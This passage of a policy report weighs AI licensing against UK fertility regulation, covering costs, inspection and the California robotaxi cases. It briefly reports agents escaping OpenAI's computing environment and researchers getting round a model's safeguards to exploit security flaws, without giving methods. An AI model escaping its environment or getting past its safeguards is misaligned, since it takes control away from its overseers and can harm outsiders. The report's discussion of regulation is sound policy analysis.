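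Enforcing the rule on transfers is also difficult. Clinics routinely ask patients whether they have a preferred embryo, and patients need not give a reason. A couple with three embryos that look equally healthy would have a one in three chance of picking the one the American company ranked highest, even if they chose at random. An inspector who obtained the company's report would still not know why they chose it. Cristina Hickman, who founded Avenues, said in BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* that she could not imagine a judge letting a clinic override the couple's choice. The difficulty she describes is real, although she is not a neutral party. She would prefer the HFEA to permit the tests and control them, and her clinic could then offer them.

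The same thing could happen at a hospital licensed for AI diagnosis. A doctor could copy a patient's notes into a chatbot that runs abroad, read its answer and type the conclusion into the record as their own. The hospital's logs would show an ordinary diagnosis by a doctor. This would be far more common than foreign embryo screening, because it can be free and takes seconds. A licence could require the hospital to block the chatbot on its own computers, but the doctor could still use it on a phone.

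An embryo has to return to a clinic before it can become a child, which gives the HFEA some control over the last step. AI advice often has no such step. If someone at home asks a foreign chatbot how much insulin to take and follows the answer, no licensed organisation is involved. A British licence can more easily control foreign AI when its output has to pass through a British institution, such as a pharmacy dispensing a prescription or a bank approving a loan.

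For inspection, the country where a model runs matters more than the country where its developer is based. Inspectors can visit a server in Leeds that runs a Chinese open-weight model, but to inspect an American model running in a data centre in Virginia, they need the cooperation of the company or the US government. The licence could deal with this by requiring the operator to keep a full set of logs in Britain, wherever the model runs.

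### AI that developers use themselves

If a government requires approval only before a model is released, the developer can lawfully use an unapproved model internally for as long as it likes.

This work now includes much of AI research. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. It put their success rate at 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

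Both sets of figures rose steeply in seven months or less, though they are not comparable with each other and Anthropic's depend on ratings by its own models. An inspector who visited Anthropic in February and returned two years later, as the HFEA's rules would allow, could miss the whole change. The escape of agents from OpenAI's computing environment in July 2026 also showed that a model can harm outsiders without being on sale.

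An activity licence could apply from a model's first day of use inside the company, much as an embryo research licence covers work that never reaches a patient. The licence could list kinds of work rather than individual projects, because licensing each project separately would be unworkable for a developer that runs thousands of experiments. It might let a model monitor training runs and suggest changes to code, but require fresh approval before the model could start a large training run without a person's agreement. Drafting emails would need no permission. The developer could report each month how much of its research the model was doing, and tell the regulator before giving a new model access to its research systems.

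The regulator would have to rely heavily on those reports, because nobody outside the developer sees its internal work. A fertility clinic has patients who may complain, as the customer of the sperm website did, so protection for whistleblowers would matter more at an AI developer than it does at a clinic.

Britain also has limited power over the companies concerned. It could license what a developer does in London, but not what Anthropic and OpenAI do in California. It could bar them from selling models in Britain unless they accepted inspections there in California, but they might well give up the British market instead. Only the United States could impose such a licence on their main research.

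### Extending the licence

A government could define the licensed activity more broadly, require suppliers to serve only licensed operators, or control the large computing sites where models run. The table shows what each could do about the gaps described above.

| Gap | Broad definition | Duty on suppliers | Control of large computing sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller or app builder | Covers any company that sells the licensed service | Developer refuses it an account unless it has a licence | Little effect on how it uses the model |
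| Extra feature in a licensed service | Covers it if the licence lists the permitted features | Supplier leaves it off until the hospital has permission | Little effect |
| Open-weight model run privately | Covers companies; individuals are hard to detect | Nobody controls access once the file is public | Catches only very heavy use |
| Foreign-hosted model | Covers British organisations that use it | Depends on the foreign company | Depends on the foreign government |
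| Internal deployment | Covers it from the first day | No outside supplier, unless the developer rents its chips | Can reveal large training runs, but not everything the model does |

In November 2023 the HFEA proposed a broad definition of fertility services that would include online ones. This would probably have covered Apricity, which announced its closure 13 months later. Baroness Owen told the Lords that ministers had promised in June 2025 to decide what to do "at the earliest opportunity" but had still not decided by January 2026 (Parallel Parliament). The King's Speech that May, which set out the government's planned laws, did not mention the reform.

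Broad wording can still leave gaps, as the HFEA found when it took advice on the meaning of "procurement". An AI law could avoid some of that doubt by covering anyone who provides, arranges or advertises a named service, such as diagnosis from medical scans. The X-ray reseller would then need a licence even if another company ran the model. A website where doctors discuss tools would not need one, as long as it did not arrange diagnoses.

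Fertility regulation already restricts who may receive some supplies. In its 2011 letter, the HFEA reminded clinics that a patient may choose a donor from a foreign sperm bank, but the bank must send the sperm directly to the clinic, not to the patient. An AI developer could similarly withhold a function, such as control of laboratory robots, from any account without the right licence. Resellers would have to check their own customers' licences too, or unlicensed operators would buy access from them.

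This works best for functions that the developer can switch on separately, and is much harder when a general-purpose model already has the ability. Suppose a developer has a million business customers, of whom 1,000 run unlicensed medical services. Software that spots 95 per cent of these, and flags 1 per cent of the others, would flag 950 offenders and almost 10,000 innocent customers. The developer could not fairly cut them all off, so somebody would have to investigate each one. It would be more practical to ask every customer to declare any licensed use, and to investigate only where the evidence was strong.

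Control of computing sites does not depend on what customers declare. A developer needs a very large data centre to train a frontier model, and a government can find and inspect one. But running a finished model takes far less computing power, and the cost is falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

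ControlAI's proposed licence for data centres would start at roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the whole 13-fold fall came from models needing fewer calculations, a task that needs 100 chips this year would need about eight next year and one the year after. The real decline in chips is probably slower, because cheaper hardware and lower prices account for some of the saving. Lowering the threshold to match would soon extend the licence to universities and ordinary businesses, and eventually to home computers. Controls on large sites can therefore delay the spread of a new ability, perhaps by a year or two, which gives hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare.

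### What remains out of reach

None of these measures would do much about people who run a downloaded model at home or privately use a foreign chatbot. A government could search people's computers and block foreign websites, but that would be a drastic intrusion just to enforce a licence, and determined users would find ways round it. Approving models before release could keep a dangerous open-weight model from being published, but only if its developer is somewhere that requires approval.

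Governments can still regulate other things that a private user needs. Someone who uses a model to design a pathogen has to get DNA and laboratory equipment, and the companies that sell them can check their customers. Such checks would not catch someone who uses a model to write malware, because they need only the computer they already have.

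## What licensing costs and how many deployments it could cover

Where a deployment can be licensed, somebody still has to pay for the inspectors. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) puts total spending at £8.8 million, a fifth more than the year before. Some of the rise was temporary, because the government gave the HFEA about £740,000 to replace old computer systems.

The HFEA had 88 staff in March 2026. A staff chart from the HFEA (2026) shows 19 inspector posts, one of them half-time. The rest include lawyers, committee secretaries, policy staff and a team that answers donor-conceived people's questions about their origins. The HFEA made 92 inspections in the year, or about five for each inspector. Inspectors may attend more than five each, because a visit can need both a clinical and a scientific inspector. They also deal with incidents, whistleblowers and clinics'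 questions during the rest of the year.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | £7.3m | £8.8m |
| Cost of regulatory work | £6.9m | £7.6m |
| Fee income | £7.0m | £6.8m |
| Average staff (full-time equivalent) | 79 | 83 |
| Active centres | 139 | 136 |
| Inspections | 88 | 92 |
| Regulatory cost per centre | £50,000 | £56,000 |
| Regulatory cost per inspection | £79,000 | £82,000 |

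The last two rows divide the cost of regulatory work by the number of centres and by the number of inspections. The HFEA's report on the sector counts 141 licensed centres for 2024–25 instead of 139, which lowers the cost per centre slightly, to £49,000. Clinics carried out more than 100,000 cycles of treatment, storage or donation that year, so regulation cost at most about £69 a cycle.

### Who pays

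A clinic pays £500 to apply for a treatment licence and £500 to renew it, which covers a tiny part of the cost of regulating the clinic. Most of the money comes from a charge on each treatment. The HFEA's *Licence fees* (2024) lists £100 for a cycle of IVF and £40 for donor insemination, and in April 2026 these charges rose to £115 and £45. At the old rate, a clinic that did 1,000 IVF cycles a year paid £100,000 and one that did 100 paid £10,000, although the smaller clinic may take almost as long to inspect.

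The HFEA bills clinics, which can pass the fee on to patients. Salisbury NHS's *Price list* adds the £115 fee to a £4,750 treatment package, an increase of 2.4 per cent. Other clinics include it in their prices. The NHS funds only 27 per cent of cycles, so patients probably pay most of the cost of regulation. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 25 September 2024* (2024) show that the board would like to stop the fee looking like a "treatment tax".

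The IVF fee is lower than it used to be, after inflation. The HFEA cut it from just over £100 to £75 in 2011 (HFEA, 2022). It then rose slowly until 2024, when the government wanted the regulator to depend less on public money. At the time, fees provided 80 per cent of the HFEA's funding (HFEA, 2024). The accounts give 85 per cent for 2025–26, while the HFEA (2026) told clinics it was about 95 per cent. These last two figures roughly agree if the grant for new computer systems is left out.

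### From 88 inspections to 5,000

The HFEA must inspect clinics every two years. An AI regulator that inspected 10,000 deployments at the same interval would make 5,000 inspections a year, about 57 times the 88 that the HFEA made in 2024–25. The next table uses the HFEA's cost and number of staff per inspection from 2024–25, and its current rate of about five inspections per inspector.

| Deployments | Inspections a year | Compared with the HFEA | Inspectors | All staff | Annual cost |
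|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.6 times | 10 | 45 | £3.9m |
| 1,000 | 500 | 5.7 times | 100 | 450 | £39m |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 57 times | 1,000 | 4,500 | £394m |

A government could afford even the total in the last row, but that is about £39,000 a year for each deployment, more than any village surgery could pay for a note-taking tool. The estimate of 10,000 deployments is also low if every organisation that uses AI for something important needs a licence.

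An AI inspection could easily cost more than a fertility one. The median HFEA employee earned about £47,000 in 2025–26, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that. Some inspections would also take longer. METR's investigation of Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time to answer a fairly narrow question. An HFEA inspector who does five inspections a year has about nine working weeks for each, and that time also has to cover all their other duties.

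Licensing AI could also cost less, mainly because many operators use the same product. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use 20 scan-reading tools between them. If it costs £500,000 a year to test each tool and £10,000 to check how a hospital uses it, then 20 tools and 500 hospital visits cost £15 million a year, compared with £39 million at HFEA rates. These prices are guesses, but testing each tool once rather than at every hospital should still save money. There is less room for this saving with fertility clinics because each has its own laboratory and embryologists.

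Inspecting remotely would save little on travel. The HFEA spent about £66,000 on trains and flights in 2025–26, less than 1 per cent of its budget. Software that reads the logs would save money only if it reduced the time inspectors spend on each case.

### Individual licences, class licences and ordinary law

The calculation suggests keeping individual licences for perhaps a hundred deployments. A larger group could have a class licence, which sets the same conditions for every operator of a given type and requires no individual application. In England, a farmer may already shoot woodpigeons to protect crops under a general licence of this kind, but must follow its conditions. Ordinary law, such as negligence and discrimination law, would cover everything else.

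The IEEE Spectrum proposal also sorts uses by risk, but a regulator needs a rule for sorting them. Four criteria seem relevant: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how much the AI does without a person's approval, and how many people it affects.

A useful definition of irreversible harm is harm that could keep spreading after the operator noticed it and switched the system off. An escaped pathogen would meet this definition, but a faulty X-ray tool would not, because it would harm no new patients once it was off. If the definition instead covered any harm that cannot be undone, it would include every deployment that could kill someone, and the reversibility criterion would add nothing to the severity criterion.

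One possible rule would require an individual licence for any deployment that could kill or seriously injure someone and meets at least one of the other three criteria. A class licence would cover other deployments that could kill or injure, and those used for decisions about people's jobs, credit or benefits.

| Deployment | Could kill or seriously injure | Harm could keep spreading | Nobody checks each action | Affects over 100,000 people a year | Result |
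|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory where a model plans experiments for robots | Yes | Yes | No | No | Individual licence |
| Company whose model clears 3,600 X-rays a day alone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Individual licence |
| System that sets insulin doses for 30 patients without asking a nurse | Yes | No | Yes | No | Individual licence |
| Scan tool at one hospital, where a radiologist confirms all 40,000 results a year | Yes | No | No | No | Class licence |
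| Software that rejects 200,000 job applicants a year automatically | No | No | Yes | Yes | Class licence |
| Tool that drafts a bank's letters for staff to check | No | No | No | Yes | Ordinary law |

The rule gives plausible answers for these six, but the laboratory qualifies only if the regulator considers what could happen if its safeguards failed. The laboratory's licence limits it to harmless microbes, so anyone who assumed that staff would always obey the licence would put "no" in the first two columns.

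The hospital's scan tool shows a worse problem, because each hospital falls below the threshold and gets a class licence however many others use the same tool. If 100 hospitals use it, it affects four million people a year, and one bad update could reach them all overnight. The regulator should therefore count everyone affected by the same product and require its supplier to hold an individual licence, while the hospitals keep their class licences. This would also help with the insulin system. If 300 clinics each used it for 30 patients, a small regulator could handle one individual licence for the supplier, but not 300 for the clinics.

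Operators would also try to stay out of the top group, most easily by having an employee approve every result without reading it. A class licence could require hospitals to report how often staff overrule the tool and how long they spend on each result, so that the regulator can move a hospital into the top group if its checks seem to be a formality.

Suppose this sorting turned 10,000 deployments into 100 with individual licences, 2,000 with class licences and 7,900 under ordinary law. Inspecting the first group every two years would take 50 visits a year. Another 50 visits could go to class licence holders chosen at random or because of complaints. These 100 visits, close to the HFEA's 92, would need about 20 inspectors and £7.9 million a year. But a typical class licence holder could expect a visit only once in 40 years. Inspections that rare would not deter much, so the regulator would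 have to rely on automatic checks of logs, reports from staff and patients, and large penalties.

### Whether licensing protects large companies

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license the most capable AI. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, suspects this would benefit companies like OpenAI. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he calls licensing inherently anti-competitive, because its first effect is to keep out everyone without a licence.

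The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Wheeler argues from experience that broadcasters gradually persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of the original licence terms meant to promote fairness and a diversity of voices. The licences made broadcasters rich, and they used the resulting political influence to protect their position.

Radio licences are a special case, though, because two stations using the same frequency in the same place would interfere with each other, so licensing one excludes the other. Wheeler himself points out that AI models are not scarce in this way. The HFEA has no quota for clinics, and the number of licensed centres rose by six in 2024–25. An AI licence could likewise be open to any operator that meets the standard.

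Scaling fees to size also helps. The HFEA's charge per treatment does this automatically, and a very small donor insemination clinic that has been registered since before July 2007 pays half the usual renewal fee. An AI regulator that needed £7.9 million from 100 individual licences could charge the 20 largest operators £250,000 each and the other 80 about £36,000 each, instead of charging every operator £79,000.

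These replies do not fully answer Wheeler, because the fee may be the smaller part of the cost. Suppose every licensed operator needs two extra staff and secure storage for its logs, which together cost £150,000 a year. That is 15 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £1 million, and 0.015 per cent for one with sales of £1 billion. The regulator could reduce the burden by publishing free logging software and standard tests, but a small company would still need someone to run them.

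Class licences answer the objection better, since a new company could start work as soon as it met the conditions. They are also fairly close to what Wheeler wants, a new agency that sets standards for everyone's AI according to its effects. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet FCC interference standards because it gave off a weak radio signal. The standards limited the signal but left the design of the toy to the manufacturer.

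Fertility clinics provide some evidence on whether licensing favours large companies. The HFEA reports that 49 of the 71 private treatment clinics it licensed in 2024–25 belonged to groups. In its 2023 review, the Department of Health and Social Care noted that such groups had developed since 2017. Licensing could have contributed, because a group can write its procedures once and use them at all its clinics. But groups also buy equipment more cheaply and spend more on advertising, and the share of patients who pay for themselves has grown, which attracts investors. Large companies have also bought more than half of Britain's veterinary practices, which need nothing like an HFEA licence. The other 22 private fertility clinics still operate independently, so licensing has not made it impossible to run a single clinic.

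### Depending on fees

Charging for each treatment is fair to small clinics but makes the HFEA's income unpredictable. In 2025–26 its fee income fell because clinics carried out fewer treatments, but its work increased. The HFEA made 11 additional inspections that year because of whistleblowers, complaints or other concerns, and applications to test embryos for new conditions rose from 45 to 84. Its regulatory work cost £802,000 more than the fees brought in. The HFEA put off some spending and recruitment, and asked the government to help cover the shortfall.

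The HFEA also relies on clinics to report how much they owe. A few had not submitted all their treatment records since September 2021, so it sent them estimated bills. It then learned that they had done less chargeable work than it had assumed, and set aside £230,000 for possible refunds. An AI regulator that charged by the number of requests a model handled would have the same difficulty, and operators would have a reason to undercount.

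The more serious worry is that a regulator might go easy on the companies that fund it. The HFEA collects fees from over a hundred treatment clinics, and if it closes one, many of that clinic's patients will go to another and the HFEA will still collect a fee. An AI company's fees could be much harder to replace. If one developer held ten of the 20 largest licences in the earlier example, it would pay £2.5 million, nearly a third of the regulator's budget. Suspending those licences might force the regulator to make staff redundant.

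The HFEA is considering an annual fee set by size band, which would make its income steadier, and expects to finish its review in early 2027. For AI, it would be even better if the Treasury collected the fees and paid the regulator a fixed budget for several years, so that suspending a licence would not reduce the regulator's income. Ministers could still cut that budget, but they would have to do so openly, and Parliament could object. Reserves would help in either case, and the HFEA aims to hold enough for six months.

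Companies also need protection from a regulator that charges too much. Thompson, in *Chief Executive's letter*, told clinics that the 2026 fee increase needed Treasury approval. The requirement is a sensible check, although the approval came later than the HFEA had hoped.

### Finding the inspectors

A regulator with enough money can still be short of inspectors. In its annual report for 2023–24, the HFEA described continuing pressure on its inspectors from staff turnover, absence, growth in the sector and complicated problems at a few clinics. If two people resign from a team of fewer than 20, it loses more than a tenth of its inspectors.

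The HFEA also uses outside scientific, counselling and nursing advisers on inspections, according to its *Inspector contact details*. In a small field, such advisers often work for the clinics. One of the scientific advisers was the Person Responsible at a licensed clinic while he sat on the HFEA's board in 2024, an interest he declared.

For AI, the shortage of inspectors would probably limit the number of individual licences before the budget did. A regulator may be able to recruit ten inspectors who understand frontier models, but a thousand would have to come largely from the companies they inspected. Not all inspectors need that expertise. A former radiographer could judge whether a hospital's staff really check the scan tool's results, and could learn to read the tool's logs. The regulator could then keep its few AI specialists for testing models and inspecting developers. It could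 also borrow staff from developers for a year or two, provided they did not inspect their own employer and could not return straight away to a job dealing with the regulator.

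## AI deployments that already need permission, and bills that would add more

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and it can bring in outside experts to help assess a company's safety evidence. After problems with these licensed AI deployments, the DMV suspended one robotaxi company and restricted another.

### Robotaxi permits in California

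California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them commercially (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing*). A company that carries passengers also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). It must offer free rides under a pilot permit but can charge under a deployment permit, as CPUC (2022) explained when it let the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo start collecting fares.

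The DMV's permits mainly cover a product, the vehicle and its driving software, though they also limit where and when it may drive. The commission's permits cover an operator and the service it sells. Needing both can slow a company down. Maxwell reports in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) that the DMV approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and south to the Mexican border in 2025, but the commission did not approve it until August 2026.

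The DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. A car must now complete 50,000 miles of tests with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before its manufacturer can apply to deploy it, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. American roads have roughly one death for every 80 million miles of driving. A car that killed someone every 100,000 miles on average, 800 times that rate, would have about a 37 per cent chance of finishing its tests without a death.

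Manufacturers must also submit a "safety case", a document that explains how the car works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety topics. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV can grant a deployment permit only if the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including changes to the level of automation or the days on which the cars run. The hypothetical biology laboratory's licence similarly lists in advance the changes that need fresh approval.

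### The suspension of Cruise

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM), to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day (CPUC, 2023). After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that had its siren and lights on, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs.

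On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran her over, then stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. Cruise said publicly that it had shown the full video. The DMV found out about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October.

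Cruise also gave the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, an incomplete account. On a video call, Cruise staff tried to play footage that included the dragging, but a technical fault stopped that part from playing. The company's written report that afternoon left out the dragging, although NHTSA had asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the video the same day but never corrected the report, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

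On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV's reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but it could not run its driverless cars in the meantime. The suspension would last until Cruise showed that it had corrected the faults.

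The DMV acted 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. The HFEA suspended Homerton about three months after the last of its three incidents. But the DMV depended on Cruise's cameras for its evidence, and might not have known what was missing if another agency hadn't told it. A permit could require the company to send the regulator the complete recording of any crash with an injury within a day.

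The CPUC then fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information (Claims Journal (2024)). NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if it kept to the terms. The penalties came to about $2.1 million, a very small sum for a company on which GM had spent billions.

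Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the time and resources they would need (GM 2024). The suspension doesn't fully explain this decision, since GM also faced strong competition, but the fines alone would hardly have changed GM's plans.

### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV's 2026 rules also let it limit the size of a company's fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars may drive. It used this power against Waymo. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Associated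 Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The restriction still lets Waymo drive on other streets, and the company gives more than half a million rides a week across its markets. The HFEA lacks a sanction this narrow and immediate.

Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and failed. It stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It returned to the freeways in late July with updated software. To return again, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has not said when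 it expects to decide.

Waymo says its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, the ban could cause some harm by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. But road workers inside a closed lane face extra risk from Waymo's cars and get nothing in return, even if the average crash rate is low. A regulator that looked only at the average might have left the cars on the freeways.

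The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it reviewed its performance. A licence in one large market can therefore affect a company's conduct elsewhere, though Waymo could have continued freeway trips in those cities.

CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, an undated list compiled after the commission suspended Cruise's passenger permits, lists Waymo as holding all four kinds of passenger permit. Amazon's Zoox has only the two pilot permits, one with a safety driver and one without.

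### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's rules distinguish the vehicle from its operator more clearly than California's do. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles used in this test must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A named company must take responsibility for how the authorised vehicle drives.

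| Object of the permission | California | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | DMV permit, which the manufacturer holds | Authorisation, with a company responsible for how the vehicle drives |
| Operator | No separate DMV licence | Licence to oversee journeys when nobody in the vehicle is in charge |
| Passenger service | Permit from the Public Utilities Commission | Permit from the government, with the consent of the local licensing authority if the service resembles a taxi |

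The separate operator's licence matters when one company develops the driving system and another runs the fleet. If a car stops in a tunnel because its software failed, the developer should answer for it. If the car then blocks the tunnel for an hour because nobody was watching the alerts, the operator is at fault. Hospitals and their AI suppliers could divide responsibility in the same way.

The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold important safety information from the government, as Cruise did in California. Most of the system is not yet in use, so Britain has no record of enforcement to compare with California's. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of passenger services from spring 2026 and expected to have the full Act working in the second half of 2027.

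### Live facial recognition in the European Union

Police who want to use live facial recognition in the EU may need permission even for a single operation. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police are looking for. The EU AI Act prohibits police from using it in public places, with exceptions, much as British law prohibits creating embryos without a licence. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

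Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which must be satisfied that the use is necessary and proportionate. The authorisation has to limit the time, the area and the people sought. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. Police must also register the system and assess its effect on people's rights.

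The permission covers a particular use of the software, so a judge can consider facts that no test of the software would reveal. Suppose a system wrongly flags one face in 10,000. If police scan 50,000 people at a railway station, they can expect about five false alerts. With the same software, five mistaken stops may be reasonable in a search for a kidnapped child but not in a search for a man who might be in another city.

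These rules have applied since February 2025, but police can use the exceptions only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it. It is too early to know whether judges often refuse permission. Case-by-case permission is practical only because these operations should be rare, as mitochondrial donation is.

Most other risky uses of AI in Europe will not need a licence. The Act classifies uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking as high-risk, but the duties it places on organisations using AI in these ways are closer to a class licence than to an individual one. An employer that uses AI to choose between job applicants will not need approval before it starts, but it will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also register their use and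 assess its effect on people's rights.

These rules were due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027 for uses like recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed rules include a separate requirement for police to get authorisation when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. Until that requirement takes effect, the Act requires a judge's approval for live recognition but not for searches of recorded footage.

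### Licensing clinical AI like a doctor

Medical licensing is another model for licensing AI. Doctors have to pass exams and then work under supervision before they can practise alone. Eric Bressman, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in a 2025 medical journal article that regulators should treat generative AI the same way. In April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a detailed plan for AI that treats patients with little or no supervision. Penn LDI, the university's health-policy institute, interviewed Bressman and Bergman about their proposals.

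Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for certain tasks in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to ask patients about their symptoms and recommend what to do next, but a clinician would have to prescribe anything. The licence would last a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

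The exam is the weakest part of this plan. Medical schools can use written exams because a student who passes has also spent years with patients and can see when someone looks ill. A model can pass without that experience, and leading models have scored above most human candidates for years. The supervised period is more informative, but even if the AI made no dangerous mistakes in 1,000 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. In a service with 100,000 visits a year, that would be about 300 dangerous mistakes a year.

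Yearly renewal would also be too slow to catch a bad update, so the licence would need rules on new versions, like those suggested for the biology laboratory.

The proposal still gets the most important thing right by tying permission to tasks and settings. Bergman criticises a White House executive order that suggests voluntary government oversight of the most powerful models before release. He points out that this oversight applies to the model, whereas "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". He also wants each hospital to check a tool on its own patients, because a supplier's good results may not carry over. His example is the Epic Sepsis Model, software meant to warn hospitals about a life-threatening reaction to infection.

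The comparison with doctors is less helpful on sanctions. The threat of losing a licence gives a doctor a strong reason to be careful, but it can't deter software, so the penalties must fall on the companies and hospitals that profit from it. Bergman agrees that the hospital or clinic should carry real responsibility.

He would have Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees. The office would certify that an AI was competent, and states would set rules on how the AI was supervised and which tasks it could do. Congress has not created the office, but Utah already lets AI prescribe some drugs, and California forbids insurers from using AI to deny coverage.

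Bergman's strongest argument is that some patients now wait weeks or drive for hours to see anyone. A regulator should compare the AI with the care those patients actually get, which may be none. It could reasonably grant the same tool a wide licence in a town with no doctor and a narrow one in a city hospital.

### When the developer decides who gets access

Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, and gave early access through a private scheme called Project Glasswing. The scheme admitted about a dozen large partners, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is closer to an ordinary application process. Individuals prove their identity online and companies can apply for whole teams, but approved users still may not do things like build malware.

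Letting the developer control access to its model has advantages. The developer understands the model and can usually see what each customer asks for. It can grant access within days and close an account within minutes if a customer misuses the model. A government licensing office would struggle to work that fast.

But Anthropic has no general legal duty to publish its criteria, explain a refusal or hear an appeal, all of which the HFEA must do for a clinic it refuses. A hospital that Anthropic left out of Glasswing might be more exposed to attack than a bank it let in, but could only ask the company to reconsider. Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest. Ritchie notes that it discussed its plans with businesses including Amazon's cloud division, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The partners may still have been well chosen, but a public licensing committee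 would have had to declare such an interest.

Britain's AI Security Institute examined Mythos before its wider release, but the government had no formal say in who could use it. The institute cannot force a company to cooperate or to act on its findings.

The US government intervened clumsily in June 2026. It learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and could use it to find and exploit security flaws. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in. The department lifted the controls later that month.

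A licensing system could have avoided this if each account had carried details of its operator and permitted uses. The government could then have suspended the security functions for unlicensed users without affecting anyone else. Nationality was also a poor test, because an American criminal could have used the same method.

### Bills before Congress

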